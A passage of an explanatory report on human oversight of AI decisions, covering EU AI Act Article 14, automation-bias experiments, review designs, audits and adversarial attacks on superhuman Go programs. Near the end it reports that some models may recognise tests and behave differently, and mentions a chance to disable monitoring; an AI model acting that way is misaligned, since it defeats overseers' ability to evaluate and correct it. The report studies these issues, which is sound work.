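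Under the old wording, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data regulator, already required human involvement to be "active and not just a token gesture". Its guidance on AI adds that reviewers must not routinely apply a system's recommendations, and should weigh each one against the available data and other relevant factors and be able to go against it. A loan officer with a detailed file can do this, but it is harder for a radiologist who has only the scan that the tool has already read more accurately.

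### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates how developers build "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, policing and medicine. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

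- understand the system's relevant capabilities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a button or a similar procedure.

Developers can explain a system's limits if its errors follow a pattern, but for unpredictable errors they can give little more than a rate.

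Awareness of automation bias is a weak protection, because experienced professionals are prone to it too and warning busy reviewers doesn't give them more time. Interpreting a system's output correctly also provides only limited help, since a radiologist may know that a score of 70% means that seven in ten such patients have a bleed and still be unable to tell whether this patient does.

An inspector can more easily confirm the power to override, by testing whether a changed report reaches the ward. But using that power often against a more accurate system would usually do harm. How hard it is to stop a system safely depends on its task. If a hospital switches off a radiology tool, the scans can return to the ordinary queue, but a vehicle on a motorway can't just stop where it is.

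Article 14 has an extra rule for systems that identify people remotely by their bodies, such as face recognition in a public square. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. However, EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. These are probably the settings where a false match would do the most damage.

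A second verifier helps more when the two make different mistakes. Suppose a system produces 100 false matches and each verifier wrongly confirms 30 of them. If their mistakes are independent, only about nine false matches get past both. But if 20 are lookalikes that would fool anybody, and each verifier wrongly confirms ten of the other 80, about 21 get past both. Two people who trust the same system for the same reason are likely to make the same mistakes.

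Article 26 separately requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) complains that nobody specifies exactly who this person should be or how companies should comply. Some flexibility is unavoidable in a law that covers both hospitals and banks. A more serious gap is that Article 14 requires effective oversight but doesn't set any share of errors that overseers must catch. The article covers much of the knowledge and power that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary, but does little about employers who reward overseers for quick approval.

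### When the duties begin

These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to apply from August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, six days before the original deadline.

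| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the AI Act, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components under certain EU product laws, such as those for medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The new regulation leaves the wording of Article 14 unchanged but allows exceptions for some products. If other EU product law already gives equal or better protection, the Commission can limit the requirements that apply, including those on oversight. The Commission must specify these cases by August 2027. Machinery has moved to a separate set of rules.

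Some systems may also stay outside Article 14 after the new dates. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a model before its deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool that went on sale to private employers in early 2027 might avoid Article 14 for years, although few AI developers leave a product unchanged for that long.

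The regulation also weakened a general duty to make sure staff understand AI. Organisations must now help staff develop this knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The separate requirement for competent, trained overseers of high-risk systems remains.

### Do overseers correct discriminatory recommendations?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has tested whether professionals correct an AI that discriminates (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). In the experiment, 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a generic AI that discriminated or one designed to be fair.

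Participants were equally likely to follow the fair AI and the generic one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic one from discriminating. Those who used the fair AI made less gender-biased choices, though their own prejudices still affected the results. In this experiment, improving the AI reduced gender bias more than relying on people to correct the AI did. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override the AI. Participants might have taken more care with real applicants and a risk of legal action, but real workloads could also leave them less time.

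Even reviewers determined to prevent discrimination might miss it, because it often appears only across many cases. Suppose a tool recommends 60% of men and 45% of equally qualified women. If a reviewer sees ten applications from each group, there is about a one-in-three chance that the tool will have recommended at least as many women as men. Each recommendation may also look reasonable by itself, so the power to reverse individual outputs is of little use to a reviewer who can't see the pattern.

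### Do oversight rules make bad tools acceptable?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some emphasise that officials must keep their discretion, and some require human input to be meaningful. Green argues that all three approaches rely on people for tasks that the evidence suggests they can't do reliably, such as judging an algorithm's quality and deciding when to override it.

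Green also objects that these policies can legitimise tools that governments should not use. An agency that wants to adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm can point to the human reviewer as a safeguard, without showing that the reviewer will catch its errors. If the algorithm then harms someone, the agency and its supplier can shift responsibility to the reviewer. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court similarly allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing partly because they kept the discretion to disregard it.

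Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to give evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

The evidence for Green's first objection is good but not uniform. The results for the bail judges and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment support it, but the results for the child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County partly count against it. Green's proposal could accommodate such cases, since it would allow oversight that an agency had shown to work. The claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because nobody knows how many of these tools governments would have rejected if they couldn't promise human oversight.

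One reply is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes several roles for people in automated decisions, including justifying the outcome, protecting the dignity of those affected and taking responsibility. Someone refused a loan may want to explain their circumstances to a person who can change the outcome, and may need a named official to answer for the refusal in court.

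This reply is stronger for appeals than for routine approval. An applicant who appeals can give the reviewer facts that the machine didn't have, such as proof that a debt belongs to somebody else. If only 50 of 1,000 rejected applicants appeal, the reviewer can also spend 20 times as long on each case as they could if they reviewed all 1,000 in the same hours. However, people who don't suspect an error, or don't have time to appeal, would get no review.

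Routine approval gives the reviewer no new facts and may make them responsible for results they don't control. A law could therefore preserve the right to contest a decision without requiring someone to approve every decision beforehand. For appeals to work, people need to know why an automated decision went against them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU Court of Justice ruled that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used.

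### Human control of military AI

The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so rules for these depend on governments and agreements between them. President Trump and President Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but their governments' accounts of the meeting differ.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" and that no major operation should begin "without a human being involved".

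The account from Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Yang and Wang's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), is more general. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times, but it does not mention weapons or military decisions. Xi had used the same phrase about human control when discussing AI in general in a July speech in Shanghai, according to CCTV News' *独家视频丨习近平：确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下* (2026), so its use in November does not confirm the commitment that Bessent described. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation.

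Neither side has explained how the military agreement will work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Bessent's remarks do not define a "major" action, so it is unclear whether a cyberattack or shooting down a single drone would count. They also do not specify what the human must do. The condition that a human be involved in launching an action would be met if a general approved an operation in which software then selected hundreds of targets, with no one checking them individually. It would also be met if an analyst approved each target after a few seconds.

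An earlier, narrower and more precise agreement came in Lima in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The people making that decision may still depend on an AI system's account of what is happening.

That dependence can be dangerous even before anyone considers using force. *世界周刊* (2026), a Chinese state television programme, recounts a CNN report that US forces prepared to board a merchant ship after an analyst used a chatbot that wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear material. Just before the operation began, an officer examined the intelligence more closely and discovered that AI had helped to produce it. A human was already involved when the analyst passed on the chatbot's mistake, but only the officer's further check stopped the boarding.

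## Designs meant to keep human review effective

A law can require a competent reviewer with the power to change a decision, but employers still have to organise the work so that the reviewer catches errors. Researchers have tested several ways to do this. Most change when or how a person sees the machine's answer, and others change which parts of the work the person does.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

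One common design makes reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's. A radiologist would read the scan, enter "bleed" or "no bleed", then see the tool's finding and keep or change the entry. This should reduce anchoring, and it prevents reviewers from approving the AI's answer without forming a view. Psychologists call this kind of design cognitive forcing.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested the design with 48 physicians, 18 of whom were still final-year medical students, in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in npj Digital Medicine in November. Participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI that, the researchers told them, was 96% accurate. Half saw the AI's answer first, and half had to give their own first. The AI got worse in steps, from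 nine correct answers on the first ten recordings to six on the next ten, five on the ten after that and none on the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Judging first did not help overall, and in the last block those who judged first got 52% right, compared with 65% for the others. The unaided first answers of those who judged first stayed about equally accurate throughout, so they must have abandoned many correct answers after seeing the AI's. Their confidence in those first answers still fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

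With 24 people in each group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Everyone went through the blocks in the same order, and the mismatched pictures make the last block hard to interpret, so the finding that judging first did harm needs to be replicated. Participants knew only each patient's age group and sex and where on the body the recording was made, while doctors in practice would have more information, such as vital signs. On the other hand, few real systems go from good to useless within 40 cases, and a slower decline would probably be harder to notice.

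Earlier studies were more favourable. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it. When the AI was wrong, people in these three groups chose the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. But people with no AI were right 49% of the time on the same questions, so these designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad suggestions. Across all questions, they made almost no difference to accuracy (57% and 56%), and deciding first was not detectably better than waiting.

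In Yan (2026), *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainee teachers at a Chinese university chose how to respond to classroom problems. When the AI's recommendation was misleading, judging the problem themselves before seeing it multiplied their odds of giving the experts' answer by 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.6). When the recommendation was good, judging first multiplied the odds by 0.82 (0.60 to 1.13), which is compatible with no loss or with a substantial one.

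That uncertainty matters because half of the AI recommendations in Yan's study were misleading, and a useful tool errs far less often. Suppose that people who see the AI's recommendation first are right in 50% of cases when it is misleading and 80% when it isn't. Under Yan's two estimates, having people judge first, before they see the recommendation, would raise the first figure to about 66% and lower the second to about 77%. Overall accuracy would then rise by about six points if half the recommendations were misleading, but fall by more than two if only 5% were. The design breaks even when the AI is wrong about 18% of the time, so it could reduce accuracy when used with a more accurate AI. If the small loss on good advice is only noise, judging first never reduces accuracy, but with a 5% error rate it adds less than one point.

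The benefit of judging a case before seeing the AI's assessment can disappear once people see it and can revise their verdict. In an experiment reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people judged defendants from witness statements, and in one of three cases the AI's assessment contradicted the evidence. In that case, 66% of those who judged first were right before they saw the assessment, compared with 37% of those who saw it before judging. After the first group saw the assessment and could revise their verdict, only 43% were right, which was not clearly better than the 34% in the other group at the same step.

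Forcing designs have also failed with more serious decisions. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study of 373 people in which three of them did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric assessments of violence risk. They failed especially among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

Agudo and colleagues' results suggest keeping the reviewer's first judgement instead of inviting them to revise it. A hospital could store the radiologist's and the tool's readings separately and send only the disagreements to a third person. It should also let radiologists enter "unsure" before they see the tool's answer, so that it learns which cases are hard. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people without AI advice declined to answer about 35% of the time, but those with advice did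 so only 1% of the time, or 7% when money was at stake.

The third person still has to work out who is right. The tool saves no time for a radiologist who reads every scan unaided, so a hospital might require an unaided first judgement on only a random tenth of scans.

### Planted errors with feedback

Airports use planted threats to keep baggage screeners alert. Software adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' bags. When a screener presses the alarm button, the system reveals whether the threat was fake, and if so the screener inspects the bag again without it. A hospital could slip deliberately wrong drafts into a radiologist's queue and reveal them before any report went out. This should make errors seem less rare, which counters the prevalence effect, and it would show how many planted errors each reviewer misses.

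*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the principle on students who searched for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary displays. Adding 50 displays with planted Ts, followed by feedback, helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without a detectable increase in false alarms. In a version with two target letters, the share of targets they found in the ordinary displays rose from 68% to 76%.

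When every planted target was the same letter, the improvement did not carry over to the other letter. Eye tracking showed that students inspected about as many items as before but looked first at shapes resembling the letter that the researchers had planted more often. Planted errors may therefore make reviewers better at finding familiar mistakes without helping them find new kinds. The researchers also planted many targets, raising the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%.

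Airports test screeners by planting images of threats in X-ray images of bags. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted threats at a European airport, where they appeared in 2.9% of bag images. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security, and screeners found 79% of those items. A screener whose score on planted threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of passing a covert test. The scores therefore give some indication of how well screeners detect real threats, although screeners found planted threats more often than real ones, perhaps because some of the planted images looked artificial.

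Scoring an individual screener reliably takes many planted threats. Buser and colleagues found that, when the threats were sufficiently difficult, about 100 per screener were enough for 70% of the variation in scores to reflect real differences between people. If 2.9% of bags contain a planted threat, each screener has to inspect about 3,400 bags to see 100. By the last six months of the four-year study, screeners were finding so many of the planted threats that it took 189 per screener to meet the same standard. An employer who wants to use the scores to retrain or dismiss people would need even more.

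Planted errors can also distort judgement. Suppose a tool gets ten of 1,000 drafts wrong and a hospital adds 30 planted errors. A reviewer who treats all errors alike now sees 40 wrong drafts and 990 right ones. If a needless change does as much harm as a missed error, a warning sign will seem to justify a change when it is about 25 times as common in wrong drafts as in right ones. For the real drafts, the correct threshold is 99 times. The planted errors have the same effect as telling the reviewer that a missed error is four times as harmful as a needless change. That may be about right, or even too low, for a brain bleed, but for a routine loan application it could lead to many pointless overrides.

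### Fewer decisions, opposing arguments and confidence displays

Reviewers might also do better with fewer, larger decisions. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every grade and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline grades and the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops were small and were designed to collect ideas for better interfaces, so they can't show that selective checking catches more errors.

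An agent can similarly ask for approval of a plan instead of each command. People reject plans much more often than single commands. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which users could verify and steer a data analysis better when the AI divided it into editable goals and assumptions. The farming analysts might have kept more control if their agent had first listed its four analytical choices on one page. However, one careless approval of a plan covers many actions, and the approval achieves little if the agent can depart from the plan without asking again.

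That page could also give the strongest case for each option. This is meant to reduce anchoring, and it suits choices between defensible methods, where the analyst needs to know that an alternative exists. Where one answer is usually right, giving both sides equal space can mislead. Suppose a tool reads 950 of 1,000 scans correctly and presents arguments for and against a bleed on every scan. If the arguments lead a radiologist to correct 30 of the 50 errors but also to reject 30 of the 950 correct readings, just over 3%, there is no net gain. As in AI debate, rhetorical tricks may also sway the reader. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem.

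Confidence displays are meant to direct attention to the cases the AI is most likely to get wrong. Buçinca and colleagues tested a condition in which the AI displayed its confidence whenever it was unsure, but people did no better than with an explanation alone. Vaccaro and colleagues' pooled results were similar. Even an accurate display helps only if the reviewer can do better than the AI on the flagged cases.

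A general accuracy figure can also go out of date. The physicians in the heart-sound trial knew the AI as 96% accurate, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest that this figure may have led them to doubt themselves rather than the AI. A hospital could replace the developer's figure with the tool's error rate from the hospital's latest audit. It could also stress the errors, since *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that such a warning made people less likely to acquire an AI's bias.

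### Rotation through unaided work

One form of rotation moves people between tasks during a shift to protect their attention. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study changed position about every 20 minutes, and the European Union limits each turn at the X-ray screen to 20 minutes. However, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, little is known about how screeners' performance changes over time, so the 20-minute limit is based more on caution than on evidence.

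Regular periods of work without the AI are meant to protect skill. Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to adopt rotation and procedures that preserve expertise. The evidence that skill fades makes this reasonable, but none of the trials described here tested whether regular unaided work prevents the loss, or how much practice would be enough.

Working unaided leads to more errors when the machine is better. If radiologists are right 85% of the time and their tool 95%, having them read one scan in 20 without it adds about five errors per 1,000 scans. The hospital can avoid most of these by running the tool afterwards and having someone examine the disagreements before the report goes out. The radiologist still gets the practice, and the hospital regularly measures how well its staff read alone.

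Practice may not restore independent judgement, though. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI later made the same kind of error without it. A radiologist who has spent months with a tool that overlooks a certain kind of bleed may overlook it on unaided days too, so those readings need to be checked against something other than the same tool.

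### Giving people and machines separate parts

All the designs so far depend on a reviewer who can recognise the right answer, or at least a wrong one. Judging a scan before seeing the tool's answer gives a radiologist a view to compare with it, planted errors keep the radiologist checking for mistakes, and unaided practice keeps their skills current. But no schedule or display will help radiologists see a bleed too faint for any of them to detect.

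The paper that divided the monitor's difficulties into capacity, attention, attitude and skills also proposes a way around them. It argues that training is unlikely to cure people of complacency towards a machine that usually works, so organisations should stop asking people to monitor one. Instead, an organisation would split a decision into parts, giving some entirely to people and automating others completely. It would automate a part only if a machine does it almost perfectly, and staff would then not interfere with the result or, in many cases, even see it.

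Both halves of this rule are necessary. A person absorbed in their own part of the work will pay little attention to the machine's part, which is safe only if the machine's part doesn't need attention. Dividing the work into smaller parts makes this easier, because a machine is more likely to be nearly perfect at one narrow step than at a whole decision. Where people and machines are about equally good at a step, they can take turns, which also gives people practice.

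New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which handles about two million injury claims a year and accepts about 96% of them, designed a system like this in 2018. The software first checks that a claim is complete, then tries to match it to a known type of accident. A statistical model trained on 12 million past claims then estimates the probability that the claim should be accepted. The software accepts straightforward claims, such as one for stitches after a cut, and passes incomplete, unusual or complex ones to staff. It can't decline a claim, so no injured person loses cover because of the software alone, though a wrong acceptance costs the corporation money.

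This works because the corporation could separate easy claims from hard ones and choose which kind of mistake the machine could make. A hospital can't copy it by letting a tool issue only all-clears, because a wrong all-clear is the more dangerous error. Letting the tool issue only positive findings would be safer, but radiologists would then have to read all the other scans, which make up most of the total.

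The proposal also treats "near perfect" and "better than human" as nearly the same standard, but they can differ widely. A tool that is right 95% of the time may be better than any radiologist, but it still makes 50 errors in 1,000 scans. If nobody is allowed to review its output, all 50 go uncorrected. That may still be the best result available, since a less accurate reader checking the output can add errors, but the hospital can't safely ignore the task. Someone has to establish that the tool is good enough and notice if it stops being so.

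### Overseeing the system instead of each output

Auditors can do that job by checking a random sample of outputs in depth, with more time and information than the original reviewer had. For a head scan, they might use a second type of scan and the patient's later records. They still need to know the right answer, but only for the sample, and they can wait for the evidence.

If a hospital audits *n* randomly chosen reports from a tool with error rate *p*, its chance of finding at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance reaches 95% when *n* is about 3/*p*.

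| Tool's error rate | Reports to audit for a 95% chance of finding an error | Time at ten minutes a report |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 10 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 500 hours |

Each time the tool's error rate falls tenfold, the audit has to be about ten times as large. If auditors check 299 reports and find no errors, the hospital can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, but not that it is below 0.1%.

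The hospital needs to decide how many errors should trigger an investigation, because a single error does not show that a tool has got worse. If the usual error rate is 1%, the hospital could audit 150 reports a month and investigate when five or more are wrong. It would then have about an 87% chance of detecting a rise to 5% in the first month, and about a 2% chance of a false alarm in a month when the rate is still 1%. If the usual rate were 0.1%, the hospital would need to audit about 1,500 reports a month to have a similar chance of detecting a rise to 0.5%.

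Large failures can be detected from far fewer cases. In the heart-sound trial, the AI got four of the second ten recordings wrong. If it had been 96% accurate, the chance of four or more errors in ten would have been less than one in 2,000. An auditor with the right answers would have had good reason to stop there, with 20 recordings left, but most of the physicians never noticed a decline. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect such malfunctions, because they can track a system's results across many patients.

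The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a similar proposal by the legal scholar Nicholson Price. Price wants the US Food and Drug Administration to have medical AI tested with minimal clinician oversight, and wants experts to audit random samples once a product is in use. Testing a tool alone shows how safe it is when the reviewer adds nothing, which is often closer to how people will use it.

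Audits need their own staff. Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run* describes an algorithm at the University of Pennsylvania Health System that predicts cancer patients' risk of death, to remind doctors to ask patients about their wishes. A routine check found a problem with the algorithm. A hospital that buys a tool to save money may not have budgeted for such checks.

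Measured outcomes can reveal errors that no reviewer could have seen at the time. A hospital can count the patients who return with a bleed after an all-clear, even if no radiologist could have found the bleed on the first scan. But outcomes may arrive late, and they often cover only cases decided one way, as when a doctor learns the truth only about patients who have a biopsy. Giving a random sample of cleared patients a further test would supply the missing outcomes, if the test is safe enough.

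Limits on irreversible actions reduce the harm from errors that everyone misses. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents can delete files, make unauthorised payments or publish private data. An employer can keep deleted files for a month and cap what an agent spends. If the cap is €200 a day and someone reconciles the accounts every week, a fault can cost at most €1,400 before that person has a chance to find it. The cap works even if nobody can tell a good payment from a bad one. But it also blocks large payments that are correct, and it doesn't help with actions whose harm is hard to measure or undo, such as emailing a patient's records to a stranger. Designers must also anticipate which actions are dangerous.

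The power to halt a system is useful only if something prompts a person to use it. Few of the physicians in the heart-sound trial would have pressed a stop button, since they thought the AI was working. An organisation should base the decision to halt a system on audit results and outcomes, and name someone who can act on them without approval from the department that benefits from the tool's speed. In a commentary summarised by the Duke Health AI Evaluation & Governance Program, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen argue that hospitals should build in the authority and practical ability to intervene at every stage, from buying a system to retiring it.

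Halting the tool can also cause harm, depending on who does the work afterwards. If the tool is right 95% of the time and the radiologists 85%, they will make 100 more errors than the tool would have in every 1,000 scans they read during a false alarm. Even if the tool's accuracy slips to 90%, it is still more accurate than the radiologists, so the hospital should normally keep using it while the developer repairs it, unless the new errors are unusually dangerous. If all errors are equally serious, switching the tool off reduces harm only once its accuracy falls below 85%. That threshold drops to 75% if the radiologists' own accuracy has fallen to 75% through lack of practice.

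## Whether human control matters once the machine is more accurate

A hospital gives its patients worse diagnoses if it stops using a tool that is more accurate than its radiologists, or if it lets the radiologists overrule the tool freely. If human oversight only makes a more accurate machine's decisions worse, perhaps people should stop overseeing the machine.

### When inattention stops mattering

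Complacency is dangerous when a machine is usually right, but practically harmless when it is right nearly every time. Drivers of automatic cars, for example, don't monitor the gearbox at all, and this does almost no harm because the gearbox hardly ever selects the wrong gear. The proposal to split tasks between people and near-perfect machines relies on this difference.

Suppose an AI tool drafts 100,000 head-scan reports and gets ten wrong. An attentive radiologist would catch six of those errors, but if the same radiologist also introduced an error into one in every 1,000 correct drafts, that would add about 100 errors. Patients would then be safer with a radiologist who approved every draft without checking it.

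Fagan (2026) applies this reasoning to company directors in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*. The board of a company that sells automated tax advice might have human specialists double-check the software whenever it updates its knowledge of the tax code. Once the software is better than the specialists, Fagan argues, directors could probably fulfil their legal duties just by making sure it stays better.

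There is also a moral argument against human control, because the errors it adds hurt people. A patient sent home with a bleed is harmed just as much when a person made the mistake as when a machine did. The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* extends this argument to government. It describes people as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and concludes that it could be "a grave mistake" not to hand control to aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues what people want.

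But a machine can outperform people and still be far less reliable than a gearbox. One program that predicted US Supreme Court rulings was wrong 25% of the time, compared with 40% for a group of 83 legal experts. Even a tiny error rate can matter if the machine makes enough decisions. A system that fails once in 100,000 cases and handles ten million a day fails 100 times a day. A driver also notices at once when the gearbox fails and can usually pull over, while a bleed the machine misses may go unnoticed until the patient collapses.

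### What a clean record proves

Someone has to establish that a machine is reliable enough to run without oversight, and the obvious evidence is a long run without failures. If the machine handles *n* cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, because a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of such a record.

If people notice only a share *d* of failures, the bound rises to about 3/(*dn*). The last column of the table applies if they notice one in five, like the radiologist who had relaxed after months of good drafts.

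| Cases without a known failure | Failures per million that the record can't rule out | The same, if people notice one failure in five |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| 30,000 | 100 | 500 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 | 5 |

If people make a fatal mistake once in 10,000 cases, a machine would have to handle about 30,000 cases without one to show that it is no worse. A busy hospital could collect that many. But if human operators cause a national blackout once in 20 years, a machine would have to run the grid for 60 years without causing one to pass the same test.

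Supporters of handing decisions to machines can fairly point out that no one requires a new doctor to complete 30,000 cases without an error. A hospital that demanded proof only from machines would leave doctors making many decisions that machines would make better. However, hospitals know from long experience how doctors fail, and two doctors seldom make the same mistake on the same day.

The bound also applies only if future cases resemble past ones. The child-welfare tool in Allegheny County began to produce wrong scores when its database returned zeros, and nobody could have predicted from its earlier record how it would behave afterwards. Fagan accepts that machines can't take over every decision in a company while circumstances change unpredictably, and expects companies to start with routine tasks they can split off.

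AI developers have reported signs that some models can tell a test from real use. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a clean test record may reveal little about how it behaves in real use. Developers could rely on records from real use instead, but the situations that worry them most, such as a chance to disable monitoring, may arise too rarely to provide much evidence.

### The flaw in superhuman Go programs

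In the board game Go, the strong record of AI programs misled people. By 2022 the best programs were far stronger than any human player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest one available to the public. Their program's training used less than 14% as much computation as KataGo's. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move.

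The attacking program lost even to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo did not detect the threat in time. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its developer explains in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about attempts to repair the flaw, that such rings rarely come up in self-play, so the program had too little data to learn how to handle them. KataGo's enormous number of games was therefore good evidence of how well it played ordinary positions, but almost none of how well it handled rings.

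Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs:

- **Training on examples of the trick.** KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training, and the original attacker then stopped winning. But further training, using only 8% of the computation spent on the defence, brought the attacker's win rate back to 92% with a slight variant of the trick. Another attacker won 91% of games against a version of KataGo with a modest amount of search, by inducing it to give away two stones for nothing.
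- **Repeated attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the defended program beat nearly all its earlier attackers. A new attacker still won 81% of games after less than 5% as much computation as the defender, although it did worse when the defender searched further ahead.
- **A different type of neural network.** Tseng and colleagues built a professional-level program on another design, and ring attacks beat that too.

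The repairs made attacks harder to find, and later programs may be sturdier. But Tseng and colleagues note that novices can easily learn to defend against the ring, so the programs were failing at something much weaker players could do. In principle, an amateur told to watch for rings could have saved KataGo from some of its losses. A less accurate overseer usually has little to add, but one could have helped here because the machine's rare failures were obvious to someone who knew what to look for.

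Supporters of handing control to the machine have two good replies. First, KataGo lost to an opponent that had practised against a copy of it. No opponent searches for weak points in a tool that detects brain bleeds, so the result is less relevant to radiology than to fraud detection, computer security or war, where opponents do search. Second, once people know about the rings, a separate program can watch for them more steadily than an amateur could. The amateur's advantage is in noticing a failure that nobody has yet described, but reviewers of reliable machines often miss even errors that are easy to recognise.

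### Failures that many copies share

A machine that is as reliable as the people it replaces can still cause worse disasters. Suppose 1,000 radiologists work in different hospitals, and each has one disastrous day in 1,000. On average, one hospital has a crisis each day, and its neighbours can help. If all 1,000 hospitals use the same tool, and it fails everywhere on one day in 1,000, the average number of crises is the same. But they all happen on the same day, about once every three years, when no hospital can help another.

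Shared failures also make a clean record less informative. A faulty update would affect every hospital on the same day, so two years without such a failure count as only 730 clean days. A fault that occurs on one day in 1,000 has a 48% chance of not appearing in that time. Counting each hospital separately would give 730,000 clean hospital-days and would make the rate appear to be below one in 240,000.

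Hospitals could reduce this risk by buying different tools and installing updates at different times. Staggering updates is cheap and probably effective. Buying different tools may help less than hoped, because the ring attack that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo also worked against other superhuman Go programs. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website with records of the games, describes another shared weakness. The professional player Ryan Li tried a complicated opening that earlier programs were known to misplay, and the program with the new type of network appeared to have developed the same weakness.

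These problems are reasons to keep the ability to stop a system and work without it for a while. Keeping that ability takes staff time even when nothing goes wrong, because people have to practise work that the machine does better. The problems don't justify having a person approve every output, since the approver would rarely catch the failure.

### Accuracy doesn't settle what to aim for

A system can be more accurate than a person only on questions that have a correct answer. Many decisions combine a question about how to reach a goal, which may have a correct answer, with a choice of goal, which may not.

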